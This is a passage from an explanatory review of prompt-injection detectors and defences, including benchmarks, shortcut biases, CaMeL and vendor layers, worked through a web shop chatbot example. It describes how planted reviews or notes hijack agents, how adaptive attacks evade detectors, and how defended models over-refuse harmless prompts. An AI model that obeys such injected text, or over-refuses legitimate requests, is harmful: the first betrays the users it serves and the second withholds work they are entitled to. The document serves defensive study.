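where $p$ is the rate for a single window. With $p$ at 1 percent and the 402 windows of a 2,000-word document, the result is 98 percent. The formula treats the windows as independent, so it exaggerates the effect when neighbouring windows share much of their text. Still, a rate that looks low for one passage can be far too high for a page full of reviews.

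### How PromptShield scores detectors

Jacob and colleagues designed the PromptShield benchmark around this problem. Its harmless texts include inputs to applications and ordinary chatbot requests, which were missing from the data of Shaheer and colleagues. Its attacks are application inputs with an added instruction. The training and test texts come from different collections and use different phrases to introduce the injected instruction, so a detector can't succeed just by memorising those phrases.

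The researchers set the detector's threshold to produce a false positive rate they are willing to accept, rather than using the usual 0.5, and then measure the share of attacks it catches. They also trained their own detector, likewise called PromptShield, by fine-tuning Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 20,000 examples. The last column of the table applies the detector's results to the example of 100 attacks in a million messages.

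| False positive rate | Attacks caught by PromptShield | Attacks caught by the best earlier detector | PromptShield's precision in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 20.4% | 0.9% |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 16.3% | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 4.3% | 8.7% |

PromptShield was far better than its predecessors, but its strictest setting would still produce about 10 false alarms for every attack caught. Much of its advantage came from its size. A smaller version based on DeBERTa, comparable in size to most earlier detectors, caught 43.2 percent of attacks at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

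A detector's score can depend a lot on the test. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, Meta reported a true positive rate of 71 percent for its Prompt Guard detector, but the true positive rate on PromptShield's texts was 12.8 percent.

Many papers summarise a detector's performance with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. Jacob and colleagues found that the AUC was a poor guide to performance at low false positive rates. Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.874 and InjecGuard only 0.765, but InjecGuard caught more attacks at three of the four false positive rates in their table. The AUC covers every threshold, including ones no shop would use because they would flag half of all harmless messages.

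The benchmark has its own weaknesses. The researchers chose the thresholds on the same texts they used for the final scores, and later regretted it because a real site can't do this. The test set had about 24,000 texts, so the threshold for a false positive rate of 0.05 percent depended on at most 12 harmless texts. A reliable test at 0.01 percent would need a much larger collection. The benchmark also leaves out conversations with several turns, tool calls and attacks optimised by computer against a model.

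### Newer results

Liu's October 2026 study fills one of these gaps by testing detectors on tool results. It uses AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. To get harmless texts, Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task without any language model and recorded the results. Liu then planted injections, ran the same calls again and labelled a result as injected if it had changed. In the simulated shop, the injections were in product names, which a marketplace seller could write.

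The study covers fifteen detectors and two language models acting as judges. The table shows how many attacks some of them caught at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The last column is for BIPIA, an older benchmark with injections in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
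| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Judge using Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

The best small detectors of 2026 do much better on tool results than most of the older ones Liu tested. But a detector's rank on one benchmark only weakly predicted its rank on another, largely because of differences in training data. A shop that chose PIGuard for its excellent BIPIA score would miss nearly half the attacks in product names and almost all of those in AgentDojo.

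These results don't show how the detectors would perform at the much lower false positive rates a busy site needs. AgentDojo provided 585 harmless results, so each threshold depended on about six of them. Horizon-Labs raised no false alarms on a separate set of 339 harmless results at its normal setting, but that is still compatible with a false positive rate of nearly 1 percent. Even a detector that caught every attack would have a precision of only 1 percent at that rate if one text in 10,000 were an injection. Liu also warns that attackers who adapt to a particular detector would lower its score.

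Monitors that read tool calls also raise mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Abbasi and colleagues found that AlignmentCheck, using an openly available Llama model, scored a hijacked session higher than a harmless one 93 percent of the time on recorded AgentDojo sessions. But if 2 percent of sessions were hijacked, fewer than one in ten of its alerts would be real. Even that rate is 200 times as high as the one in the shop example.

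Results were worse still in an eBay study, *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), which combined several benchmarks into a test of 47,611 texts. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, a judge using GPT-5.5 caught 8.4 percent of attacks, and the larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 1.2 percent. Jev, a commercial model that its maker trained to give reliable probabilities, did best, catching 12.5 percent. The choice of texts probably explains much of the difference from Liu's results. Most of the attacks came from BIPIA, on which Prompt Guard 2 also did badly in Liu's study, and nearly all the harmless texts came from PIDS-Bench, which includes many that resemble attacks.

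Lan and colleagues also tested a system in which a fast detector decides the clear cases and sends uncertain ones to the judge. This could save a lot of time, since Prompt Guard 2 took about 0.04 seconds per text and the judge took 3.9 seconds. But to miss no more than 1 percent of attacks, the system had to send about 92 percent of texts to the judge, and it still wrongly blocked more than 40 percent of harmless texts.

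This failure comes partly from the judge's threshold, which the researchers chose to avoid missing attacks. On the texts they used to set it, the judge caught every attack but also flagged 98.6 percent of the harmless texts. The fast detectors were also often confident when they were wrong. Before any adjustment, the larger Prompt Guard 2 rated the attacks it missed as only about 1 percent likely, on average, to be attacks, so a rule that forwarded only uncertain cases would have let most of them through.

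## Why detectors miss attacks and flag harmless text

Changing a detector's threshold can't correct the mistakes it makes with confidence. Many of these mistakes come from its training examples, and others occur because it never receives relevant information.

### Learned shortcuts

A classifier learns whatever separates attacks from harmless texts in its training data. If most of the attacks contain the word "ignore" and few of the harmless texts do, it can score well by relying on that word. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. One shortcut in Shaheer and colleagues' data was whether a text was a command or a statement.

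Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, looked for shortcuts in five detectors and in two training methods, StruQ and SecAlign, that teach the main model itself to resist injections. They write $\phi(x)$ for a surface feature of a text $x$, such as a particular word, and $z$ for the label "attack" or "harmless". They expect a shortcut when

$$I(\phi(x); z) \gg I(\text{intent}(x); z),$$

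where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Taken literally, this can't happen in correctly labelled data, because the intent then determines the label. But a shortcut only has to predict the labels nearly as well as the intent does and be easier to learn.

Li and colleagues tested for three biases, using only harmless prompts. To measure position bias, they put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt. After training with StruQ, the Llama 3 model refused 6 percent of questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, when they came first and 90 percent when they came second. The original Llama 3 refused 0.5 percent of first questions and 4 percent of second ones. Mistral, another openly available model, refused 1 percent of first questions and 90 percent of second ones after training with SecAlign. They attribute this to training data in which the attack usually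 follows a legitimate task. The refusals are errors only if the user asked both questions, because the model should not answer a question that came from a stranger's document.

A defence has token trigger bias if words common in attacks make it more likely to reject harmless text. The researchers tested the five detectors on 113 harmless prompts that each contained three such words, then removed the words and tested again. The table shows the share of prompts each detector flagged, with its result on 3,978 ordinary harmless prompts for comparison.

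| Detector | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with trigger words | Same prompts, trigger words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The paper overstates the evidence when it reports that a single trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50 percentage points. The figure comes from comparing two different sets of prompts, and the prompts in the second set have three trigger words each. Removing the words is a better test because the rest of the prompt stays the same. This reduced false alarms by 30 percentage points for ProtectAI v2 and by 11 for Lakera Guard. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 13 prompts with the words and only two without them. Lakera Guard still flagged almost half of the prompts without the trigger words,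 so other features of the prompts must also raise its score.

The evidence for the third bias, poor performance on unfamiliar topics, is weaker. Mistral's average accuracy on three sets of exam questions fell from 23 percent to 12 percent with StruQ and 10 percent with SecAlign. But these averages match the results for the two-question prompts, so position bias could explain the whole drop.

### Harmless text that looks like an attack

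Trigger words are a problem for a shop because customers use them too. A customer might ask whether they can ignore the label's warning about tumble drying, or paste in a security warning from the checkout page and ask what it means. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, named the resulting false alarms "over-defense" and built a test for them called NotInject, which includes the 113 prompts with three trigger words.

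To find the words, Li and Liu ranked vocabulary by frequency in known attacks and in harmless prompts, and picked the words that ranked much higher in the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed unsuitable ones. GPT-4o mini wrote 339 harmless sentences, each containing one to three of the remaining words. Each of the four openly available detectors in the study classified fewer than 60 percent of the sentences correctly. NotInject results have to be read alongside results on real attacks, because a detector that never raised an alarm would get a perfect score on NotInject.

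Li and Liu also proposed a remedy. They trained a detector, also called InjecGuard, and then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token that InjecGuard flagged had become a shortcut. They then had GPT-4o mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing these tokens and added the sentences to the training data. The resulting detector averaged more than 83 percent accuracy across attacks, ordinary harmless prompts and NotInject.

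Later tests show that the remedy did not carry over to other kinds of text. Liu found that InjecGuard gives exactly the same scores as PIGuard, the detector that did well on BIPIA and badly on AgentDojo. At its normal threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5 percent of the harmless tool results from AgentDojo, enough to block 59.8 percent of the tasks. One flagged result was a simulated bank's confirmation that a password had been updated, which contains no instruction. The format of the results seems partly responsible. On a related set of tool results, removing the field names to leave only the values reduced PIGuard's false alarm rate from 20.0 to 6.7 percent, and the detector still caught almost the same share of attacks.

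A detector's false alarm rate on ordinary prose is a poor predictor of its rate inside an agent. Of the harmless text in Liu's study, ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5 percent of web pages and 1.2 percent of emails, but 66.9 percent of the results from the simulated shop and airline in τ-bench.

Shire and Kim tested detectors on harmless prompts about security and related subjects. They took 872 from public collections and wrote another 600 to resemble attacks. Their DeBERTa detector flagged 1.2 percent of ordinary harmless texts, but 31 percent of the public prompts and 48 percent of the ones they wrote. The simple keyword rules flagged none of the ordinary texts, but 23 percent of the two sets of prompts combined. Both Google and Khodayari's team also got false alarms from articles about injection when they searched the web.

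Raising the threshold did not solve the problem. In one training run, 32 percent of the 1,472 prompts scored at least 0.9, as high as real attacks. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for three detectors, each trained five times, looking for one that gave a false alarm rate of at most 10 percent on the public prompts and an F1 score of at least 0.95 on the ordinary test. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are attacks with the share of attacks caught. No threshold met both conditions. With F1 at 0.95 or higher, DeBERTa's lowest false alarm rate averaged about 23 percent.

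Shire and Kim then expanded the training data with harmless examples that resemble attacks. This nearly eliminated false alarms on the prompts they had written, but most of the false alarms on the public prompts remained. Examples that match the public prompts more closely might work better, though Shire and Kim did not test this. They stress that their prompts are meant to provoke errors. A shop whose customers rarely discuss security would see far fewer false alarms.

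Some newer systems raise far fewer false alarms. The Horizon-Labs detector, which raised none on AgentDojo's harmless results, flagged 0.7 percent of those from τ-bench and 1.1 percent of ordinary documents, emails and web pages. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a general safety filter called LLaDA-Guard flagged none of the NotInject sentences. Granite, the filter with the most false alarms, flagged 1.8 percent of sentences with one trigger word and 10.6 percent of those with three. But general safety filters look for many kinds of harmful content, and a low false alarm rate may only mean that they miss injections. In Shire and Kim's tests, Llama Guard 3 flagged 18 percent of the security prompts and caught only 42 percent of attacks.

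### When the same sentence is a request or an attack

A detector that receives only the text will make mistakes even if it doesn't rely on shortcuts. Suppose the web shop's chatbot can change the delivery address of an order, and it reads the sentence "Please send order 5207 to 14 Mill Lane instead."

| Where the sentence appears | What the customer wants | Should the chatbot change the address? |
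|---|---|---|
| The customer's own message | A new delivery address | Yes |
| A note from the customer's sister, pasted into the chat | The chatbot to do what the note asks | Yes |
| The same note, pasted into the chat | A Spanish translation of the note | No |
| A product review | To know whether a jacket is waterproof | No |

A detector that reads only this sentence gives it the same score every time, so whatever the threshold, it will either block two legitimate requests or let through two sentences that the chatbot should not obey. If the detector also receives the sentence's source, it can distinguish the customer's message from the review. It still can't distinguish the two cases involving the sister's note, because the text and its source are the same in both and only the customer's request differs.

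For this reason, *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies an injection together with the user's task and the system that reads the injection.

Wang and colleagues call a task "context-dependent" if the agent has to decide what to do from what it reads during the task. In their February 2026 review, 34 of 41 defences could not support such tasks on their own, and none of the five benchmarks they examined included any. A defence that makes an agent ignore instructions in everything it reads can therefore score very well on these benchmarks, even though it would stop the shop's chatbot from acting on the sister's note.

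Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on AgentPI, their benchmark of context-dependent tasks. One defence, which enforces rules about tool calls, stopped nearly all attempts to make the agent use an unauthorised tool. But with this defence, the agent completed fewer than 30 percent of its tasks even when nobody was attacking it. Attacks that changed a detail of an authorised action, such as an account number, often succeeded against every defence. The tests used only GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, so they are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes defences make than of current success rates. *ARGUS* (2026) also reports that existing defences perform poorly on context-dependent tasks, although attacks very rarely succeed against them on the usual benchmarks.

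One remedy is to give the detector the user's request along with the text. A language model acting as a judge could then tell the two uses of the sister's note apart, but small detectors don't necessarily benefit. When Liu added the user's request to the input of a detector called Sheltron, its false alarm rate on harmless τ-bench results rose from 4.4 to 69.7 percent. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so the unfamiliar input format may be the cause.

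The user's request may also be too vague to show whether an instruction is authorized. A customer who tells the chatbot to follow the instructions in the note probably has the address in mind. If the note also contained an instruction to list the customer's past orders, the judge would have to guess whether the customer had permitted that too. AgentPI includes attacks that exploit such open-ended permission.

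### Gaps in the training and test data

Damianakis and Psounis merged 20 public datasets into PICorpus, which contains 444,498 distinct attack instructions. They classified 8,663 texts from it by the six mechanisms of PIAtlas. They counted a benchmark as covering a mechanism if at least 5 percent of its texts use that mechanism. Of the agent benchmarks that researchers commonly use to test defences, ASB and InjecAgent each cover two mechanisms, and AgentDojo and AgentDyn each cover four.

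A detector trained on such a benchmark may see few or no examples of the missing mechanisms, and will catch those attacks only if they share features with the ones it has learned. A test drawn from the same benchmark leaves out the same attacks, so the detector's score is evidence of little beyond how well it handles the mechanisms the benchmark includes.

The gaps matter more if real attackers use these mechanisms. Damianakis and Psounis compared the benchmarks with 4,000 texts from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant protected by several defences. One mechanism appeared in 69 percent of the competition texts but only 5 percent of the benchmark texts. ASB exaggerates the difference somewhat, because it supplies about 2,000 of the 4,663 benchmark texts and hardly ever uses that mechanism. Without ASB, the benchmark share would be between 9 and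 10 percent. The competition texts include failed entries, so the 69 percent reflects what contestants tried, whether or not it worked.

Collecting more texts does not automatically close the gaps. Chang and colleagues point out that LLMail-Inject contains 208,095 distinct attacks but only four scenarios. They describe injections by nine properties with two possible values each, such as whether the source is trusted and whether the attack tries to change the agent's memory. Each pair of properties allows four combinations, so there are

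$$\binom{9}{2} \times 2^2 = 144$$

in total. Nineteen of them appear in none of the nine benchmarks that Chang and colleagues examined. The gaps are mostly among attacks with two unusual properties, where 15 of 36 combinations are missing.

The text around an attack also affects what a detector learns. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu inserted into product names in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool results. PIGuard did no better on these 53 than on the other nine, catching 52.1 percent of the tool results that contained one of the 53 and 55.8 percent of those that contained one of the nine. Horizon-Labs caught every attack in this test, although Liu found none of the 62 instructions in the five relevant datasets used to train it. Those datasets consist of documents and tool responses with injections planted in them, so they resemble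 what an agent reads.

For the web shop, a detector's published score therefore matters less than a trial on the shop's own reviews and order records, with known attacks of every type inserted. Even a good result would only apply to those attacks. Attackers who adapt to a published defence succeed far more often than fixed attacks do in tests.

### When an imperfect detector is still useful

Defenders can reply that a detector doesn't have to catch everything, because it makes attacks more expensive and warns the site that someone is trying. Liu recommends using detectors in this limited role, as one filter among other defences. Suppose a detector flags each attempt independently with probability $t$. An attacker then needs an average of

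$$\frac{1}{1-t}$$

attempts to get one past it. With the 82.2 percent that Horizon-Labs caught on AgentDojo, this is between five and six attempts. With PIGuard's 2.1 percent, it is barely more than one. Real attempts are not independent, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly the benefit disappears as a detector gets worse.

Having to make extra attempts deters an attacker only if failed attempts have significant consequences. If the shop accepts reviews only from people who have bought the product, each new attempt may require another purchase. An alarm also gives an employee a reason to delete the review and check the account's other posts. In the chat window, a visitor can rephrase a message and try again within seconds, so the same detector does little to deter attacks unless the shop also limits messages or blocks repeat offenders.

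The warnings are useful only if someone reads them, which is unlikely when nearly all of them are false. An imperfect detector is better suited to checking reviews before they are stored than to checking live messages, because an employee can look at a suspicious review the next day without keeping a customer waiting. A detector that makes an attacker try six times is too little protection for an agent that can do serious damage after one successful attack.

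To improve security, a detector also has to stop attacks that the model would otherwise have followed. Chang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, on 40 attacks from AgentDojo's simulated office. The model resisted all of them without help, so a detector could not have made it safer against them. The researchers then had a language model rewrite the attacks with a different combination of properties, and seven of the 40 new versions succeeded.

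Adding a DeBERTa detector reduced this from seven to three, as did adding PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected text. With only 40 cases, the drop could be partly due to chance. The agent completed far more of the user's tasks with PromptArmor (36 of 40) than with the DeBERTa detector (16 of 40).

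## Limiting the damage when an injection succeeds

A detector in front of the shop's chatbot will miss some attacks, and the model will follow some of those. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP's 2026 advice is to assume this will happen when designing the rest of the system, and to restrict what the model may do and where its output may go. David C calls injection a residual risk that no product can remove, and recommends safeguards that don't depend on a model's judgement.

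OWASP also advises giving a model as few tools as possible, with the fewest functions and permissions. The shop's order lookup, for example, could return only the status and shipping date, so an attacker couldn't use an injected instruction to steal a delivery address through it.

### Six limits for the shop's chatbot

Suppose the shop now also lets its chatbot cancel orders, and an attacker has planted a review that the model obeys.

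| Limit | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The order system takes the customer's identity from the login | Reading or cancelling a stranger's order | Misuse of the customer's own orders |
| The chat window shows replies as plain text | Scripts, and images that carry data to another server | False advice, or a web address that the customer copies by hand |
| The server contacts only addresses on a fixed list | Requests to internal services or the attacker's server | Leaks through a listed address that the attacker controls |
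| The model's database account can only read | Changed or deleted records | Reading private data |
| The customer confirms each cancellation | Cancellations that the customer notices and rejects | Cancellations approved without reading |
| The shop logs failed tool calls | Nothing directly, but it can expose an attacker who is still testing | Attacks that work first time or need no tool |

The shop can keep read-only access and still let customers cancel orders if it puts cancellation in a separate function that can only cancel one order for the logged-in customer.

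Logging works because, as David C points out, attackers probably have to refine an attack before it succeeds, and failed tool calls may reveal those early attempts. A customer might mistype an order number once, but a hundred rejected lookups from one account are unlikely to be innocent. David C suggests that developers may also need to log the model's full input and output. A shop's logs would then contain customers' personal details and would need to be protected.

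None of the six limits stops a review that makes the chatbot recommend a competitor, because that reply is ordinary text.

### Dropping privileges

David C also quotes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A reviewer has no right to see other customers' orders, so the chatbot should not be able to look up orders while a review is in its context, even if the logged-in customer could. The model then can't serve as a confused deputy, because it has no privileges that the attacker lacks.

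The rule complicates even the harmless question about the blue rain jacket and order 5120. The application has to look up the order, switch off the lookup and only then fetch the reviews. If the customer then wants to cancel the order, the chatbot can't do it in the same context. The shop has to start a new context without the reviews or offer a cancel button outside the chat.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proves a version of this rule with Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The proof compares an agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. If $L$ stands for the set of leaks that an attacker can obtain, the agent is secure when

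$$L_{\text{agent}} \subseteq L_{\text{reference}}.$$

An injection must not reveal anything that the attacker couldn't have learned from the agent's normal work. If Alice has told her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, an injection that obtains the calendar leaks nothing new, since the attacker could have gotten it by asking for a meeting. Obtaining her password reset code would be a leak, because the assistant wouldn't normally send it to the attacker.

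Dongol proves that an agent meets this condition if the software around it permanently revokes every tool an injection could call, no later than the first time the agent reads untrusted text. In the shop, those tools would have to include displaying images from other servers. If the software revoked the tools even one step later, a model that had read a malicious review could call one before then.

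The proof assumes that the agent fixes its plan before it reads anything untrusted, that each injection triggers a single tool call, and that whether the model obeys an injection doesn't depend on the secrets. It also assumes that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their exact timing. The proof covers only leaks, so it doesn't rule out an injection that cancels an order without revealing anything. Nor does it apply to an agent that chooses each tool call as it goes, as the shop's chatbot does. Dongol notes that developers have to check separately whether the agent can still do its job, because an agent with no working tools would pass the test.

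### Patterns for narrower assistants

The shop could rebuild its chatbot so that untrusted text has less influence over its actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this, all of which aim to make it impossible for untrusted text to trigger a harmful action once an agent has read it.

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
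|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Make the model pick the wrong action |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change what goes into those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and the application combines the answers | Falsify the answer about its own document |
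| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads the untrusted text | Corrupt the values that the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | Corrupt the data that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the query that the model made from the message |

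For a furniture shop's support chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector or context minimisation. With the action selector, the application compares each message with a list of permitted requests and refuses any that isn't similar enough to one of them, so a customer with a reasonable question that nobody anticipated gets no help. Context minimisation makes it harder for a visitor to talk the chatbot into a discount. The model turns the visitor's message into a database query for current offers, and the application deletes the message before the model writes the answer.

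Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend map-reduce for an assistant that, unlike the furniture chatbot, reads customer reviews. This design deals with the attack that the six limits left open. In the clothing shop, a model would read each review of the rain jacket separately and fill in a short form with "yes", "no" or "not mentioned" for whether the jacket kept the buyer dry. Ordinary code would then count the answers. The planted review can still produce a false "no", as any dishonest review can. But it can't name a competitor, because the form has no space for one, and it can't affect how the model reads the other reviews.

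The chatbot loses detail as a result. It can report that two buyers stayed dry, but it can't report that one of them found the hood too small unless the form has a field for hoods. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss such drawbacks case by case but don't measure them. More broadly, they think developers can secure assistants built for one job, but that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they depend on the current kind of language model.

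### CaMeL

The best-known attempt at a more general design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how CaMeL extends the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, the planning model sees only the user's request and refers to the reading model's results by name, without seeing their contents.

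Suppose a customer uploads a note from their sister and asks the shop's chatbot to send order 5207 to the address in it. The planning model never sees the note, so instructions in the note can't make it do anything else. But a malicious note can still make the reading model return the wrong address, and the planning model will pass that address on without seeing it.

CaMeL closes this gap by having the planning model write a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the sister's note, the program might look like this:

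```
note = read_file("note.txt")
address = reading_model("Find the delivery address", note)
change_delivery(order=5207, address=address)
```

CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which records where every value came from. The address came from the note, so the interpreter marks it as untrusted. Before running the last line, the interpreter checks a policy the developer wrote for `change_delivery`. The policy might accept any address already in the customer's account and require the customer's approval for all others.

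This stops the note from adding a step to the program, and values from the note can't reach a sensitive function unless a policy permits it. Both protections depend on ordinary software rather than on the model's resistance to injection, which is why Willison called CaMeL the first credible defence that didn't simply add more AI.

CaMeL trusts the user's message, so it doesn't protect against a visitor who attacks the shop directly, or against malicious text that a customer pastes into the chat. The shop still needs its ownership checks for those cases. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that CaMeL also doesn't inspect what the assistant tells the user. If a customer asks for a summary of the reviews, a planted review can make the reading model write a false summary. This breaks no policy, because the program runs as planned and the text goes only to the customer.

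*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that the guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to systems in which agents call one another. The paper's extended version of the defense tended to reduce usefulness less with more capable models.

### What the separation costs

Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67 percent of AgentDojo's simulated tasks in its original evaluation. The figure is second-hand, and their reference list gives the wrong paper for CaMeL.

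Other researchers who ran CaMeL got lower figures. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) compared it with a rival system on all four of AgentDojo's task sets. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, built a similar design and tested it with and without checks on data flow.

| System tested | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
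|---|---|---|
| CaMeL with policy checks, banking only (Garby and colleagues) | 37.5% | None |
| CaMeL, all tasks (*SecureClaw*) | 29.9% | 0 of 629 |
| SPA, fixed plan only | 53.0% | 4 of 949 |
| SPA, fixed plan and data checks | 29.0% | 0 of 949 |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the models and settings differed. *SecureClaw* also had to adapt CaMeL's code to its test, and there was a conflict of interest because it was comparing CaMeL with its own system. That system completed 59 of the 97 harmless tasks, while CaMeL completed 29. But the results consistently show that policy checks reduce the number of tasks a system completes. Garby and colleagues found that switching them on cut the number CaMeL completed by about half.

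In SPA, the fixed plan alone stopped all but four attacks. Adding the data checks stopped those four but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. The test makes the checks look less useful because it favours fixed plans. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking set and found that in 97 of them the attack needed a tool that the user's task would never call. A fixed plan normally defeats those attacks by itself. An attacker who targets data instead, such as the account number on an invoice, would succeed more often without the checks.

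The checks block so much because they can't distinguish ordinary tasks from attacks. More than half of SPA's runs with data checks were stopped before they started, usually because the plan passed untrusted text to a sensitive action. Ordinary tasks such as paying an invoice or sending a parcel to the address in a sister's note also do this.

Garby and colleagues recovered most of the lost usefulness by letting the planning model mark individual untrusted values as acceptable. Their agent completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks on, and the attack succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and an attacker had replaced the file. No rule about where data comes from can separate the right payment from the wrong one in these cases, because the user asked the agent to follow the file.

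Separation also uses more computing. With GPT-4o, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fixed plan suits some work badly, however good the planner is. A programmer looking for a bug, for example, decides what to try next after seeing what the last attempt did. The paper instead proposes that one agent read everything and send short hints to a second agent, which holds the tools. The hints are short because attacks on the strongest models have tended to need long texts, so the design offers no guarantee against a short attack. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found planning ahead workable even for agents that operate a computer through its screen, though the main difficulty was again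 tasks that depend on data the agent sees along the way.

### Asking the user

When a rule isn't enough to determine whether an action is legitimate, the system can ask the user, whose approval should cover only that exact action. Dongol considers an assistant that needs Alice's approval before it sends a message. If her approval covers the next message whatever it contains, an injected instruction can make the assistant send out her private data in place of the reply she approved. If it covers only the exact reply, the software blocks any other message. The shop's customer should therefore approve the cancellation of order 5120, not cancellations in general. Ordinary code should write the approval question from the pending tool call, since a hijacked model might describe the action misleadingly.

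Many people approve such requests without reading them. Willison worries about any design that makes users think about security policies, and notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing attack when jet-lagged. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues raise the same concern, citing studies of mental fatigue, app privacy notices and trust in algorithms. Those studies suggest that careless approval is likely, but they don't measure how often people would approve an injected action.

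How much this weakens confirmation depends on how often the system asks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect people to be willing to review an email before their assistant sends it, at least on a desktop, but consider constant approvals impractical for a programmer who uses an agent to save time. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, propose asking only about changes that involve untrusted data and actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders. The shop's chatbot would rarely need to ask. A customer who has just asked about a jacket has a good chance of noticing an unexpected question about cancelling an order. Some will still click "yes", so the shop should also make cancellations easy to reverse.

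### How Google and OpenAI combine layers

Large vendors combine fixed limits with detectors and trained resistance. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes the defences around Google's Gemini assistant in Gmail, Docs and related products. The fixed limits include user confirmation, URL sanitisation and rules on how the assistant may chain tools together. Google manages these through a central policy engine, so its staff can block a newly discovered attack by changing a setting, which is faster than retraining a detector. Google also generates variations of newly reported attacks to retrain the detectors, refine the instructions of models that check for attacks, and train Gemini to ignore embedded commands.

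Gavish writes that this training has reduced the success rate of attacks without making Gemini less efficient at routine work, but gives no figures. Google presumably has them, because it tests each improvement by running simulated attacks with the defence on and off.

OpenAI offers stricter limits through an optional setting called Lockdown Mode. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for business, education and healthcare plans, and a June update extended it to personal accounts. Lockdown Mode targets the last of the three conditions for data theft, a way to send data out, so it lets ChatGPT read only stored copies of web pages. It also turns off Agent Mode and Deep Research, stops ChatGPT from downloading files, and restricts images in replies.

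According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page as of early December 2026, the mode doesn't restrict network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In workplaces that manage their own accounts, it doesn't automatically disable every connected app, so administrators have to choose which ones to allow. OpenAI advises them against allowing any action whose effects an attacker might see. It also warns that data could still escape through permitted apps or newly discovered techniques, and that an instruction hidden in an uploaded file could still cause a wrong answer.

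Willison (2026) welcomed the mode because it doesn't rely on an AI to judge what is safe, but inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against someone determined to steal data. That inference is fair, given that OpenAI decided to offer something stronger, but it doesn't show how often such a theft would succeed. The default settings include other protections, such as measures against leaks through web addresses.

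OpenAI said in February that most users don't need Lockdown Mode, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, later said the loss of features was worthwhile for people at elevated risk. This reasonably answers the objection that strict limits remove what makes an assistant useful. Someone who wants an agent to book travel loses the whole service in Lockdown Mode, while the shop's customers lose almost nothing when the order system checks who they are. Users can also switch the mode off for a single chat, most likely when they need live web pages, and ChatGPT may then read an attacker's page with the outbound routes open again.
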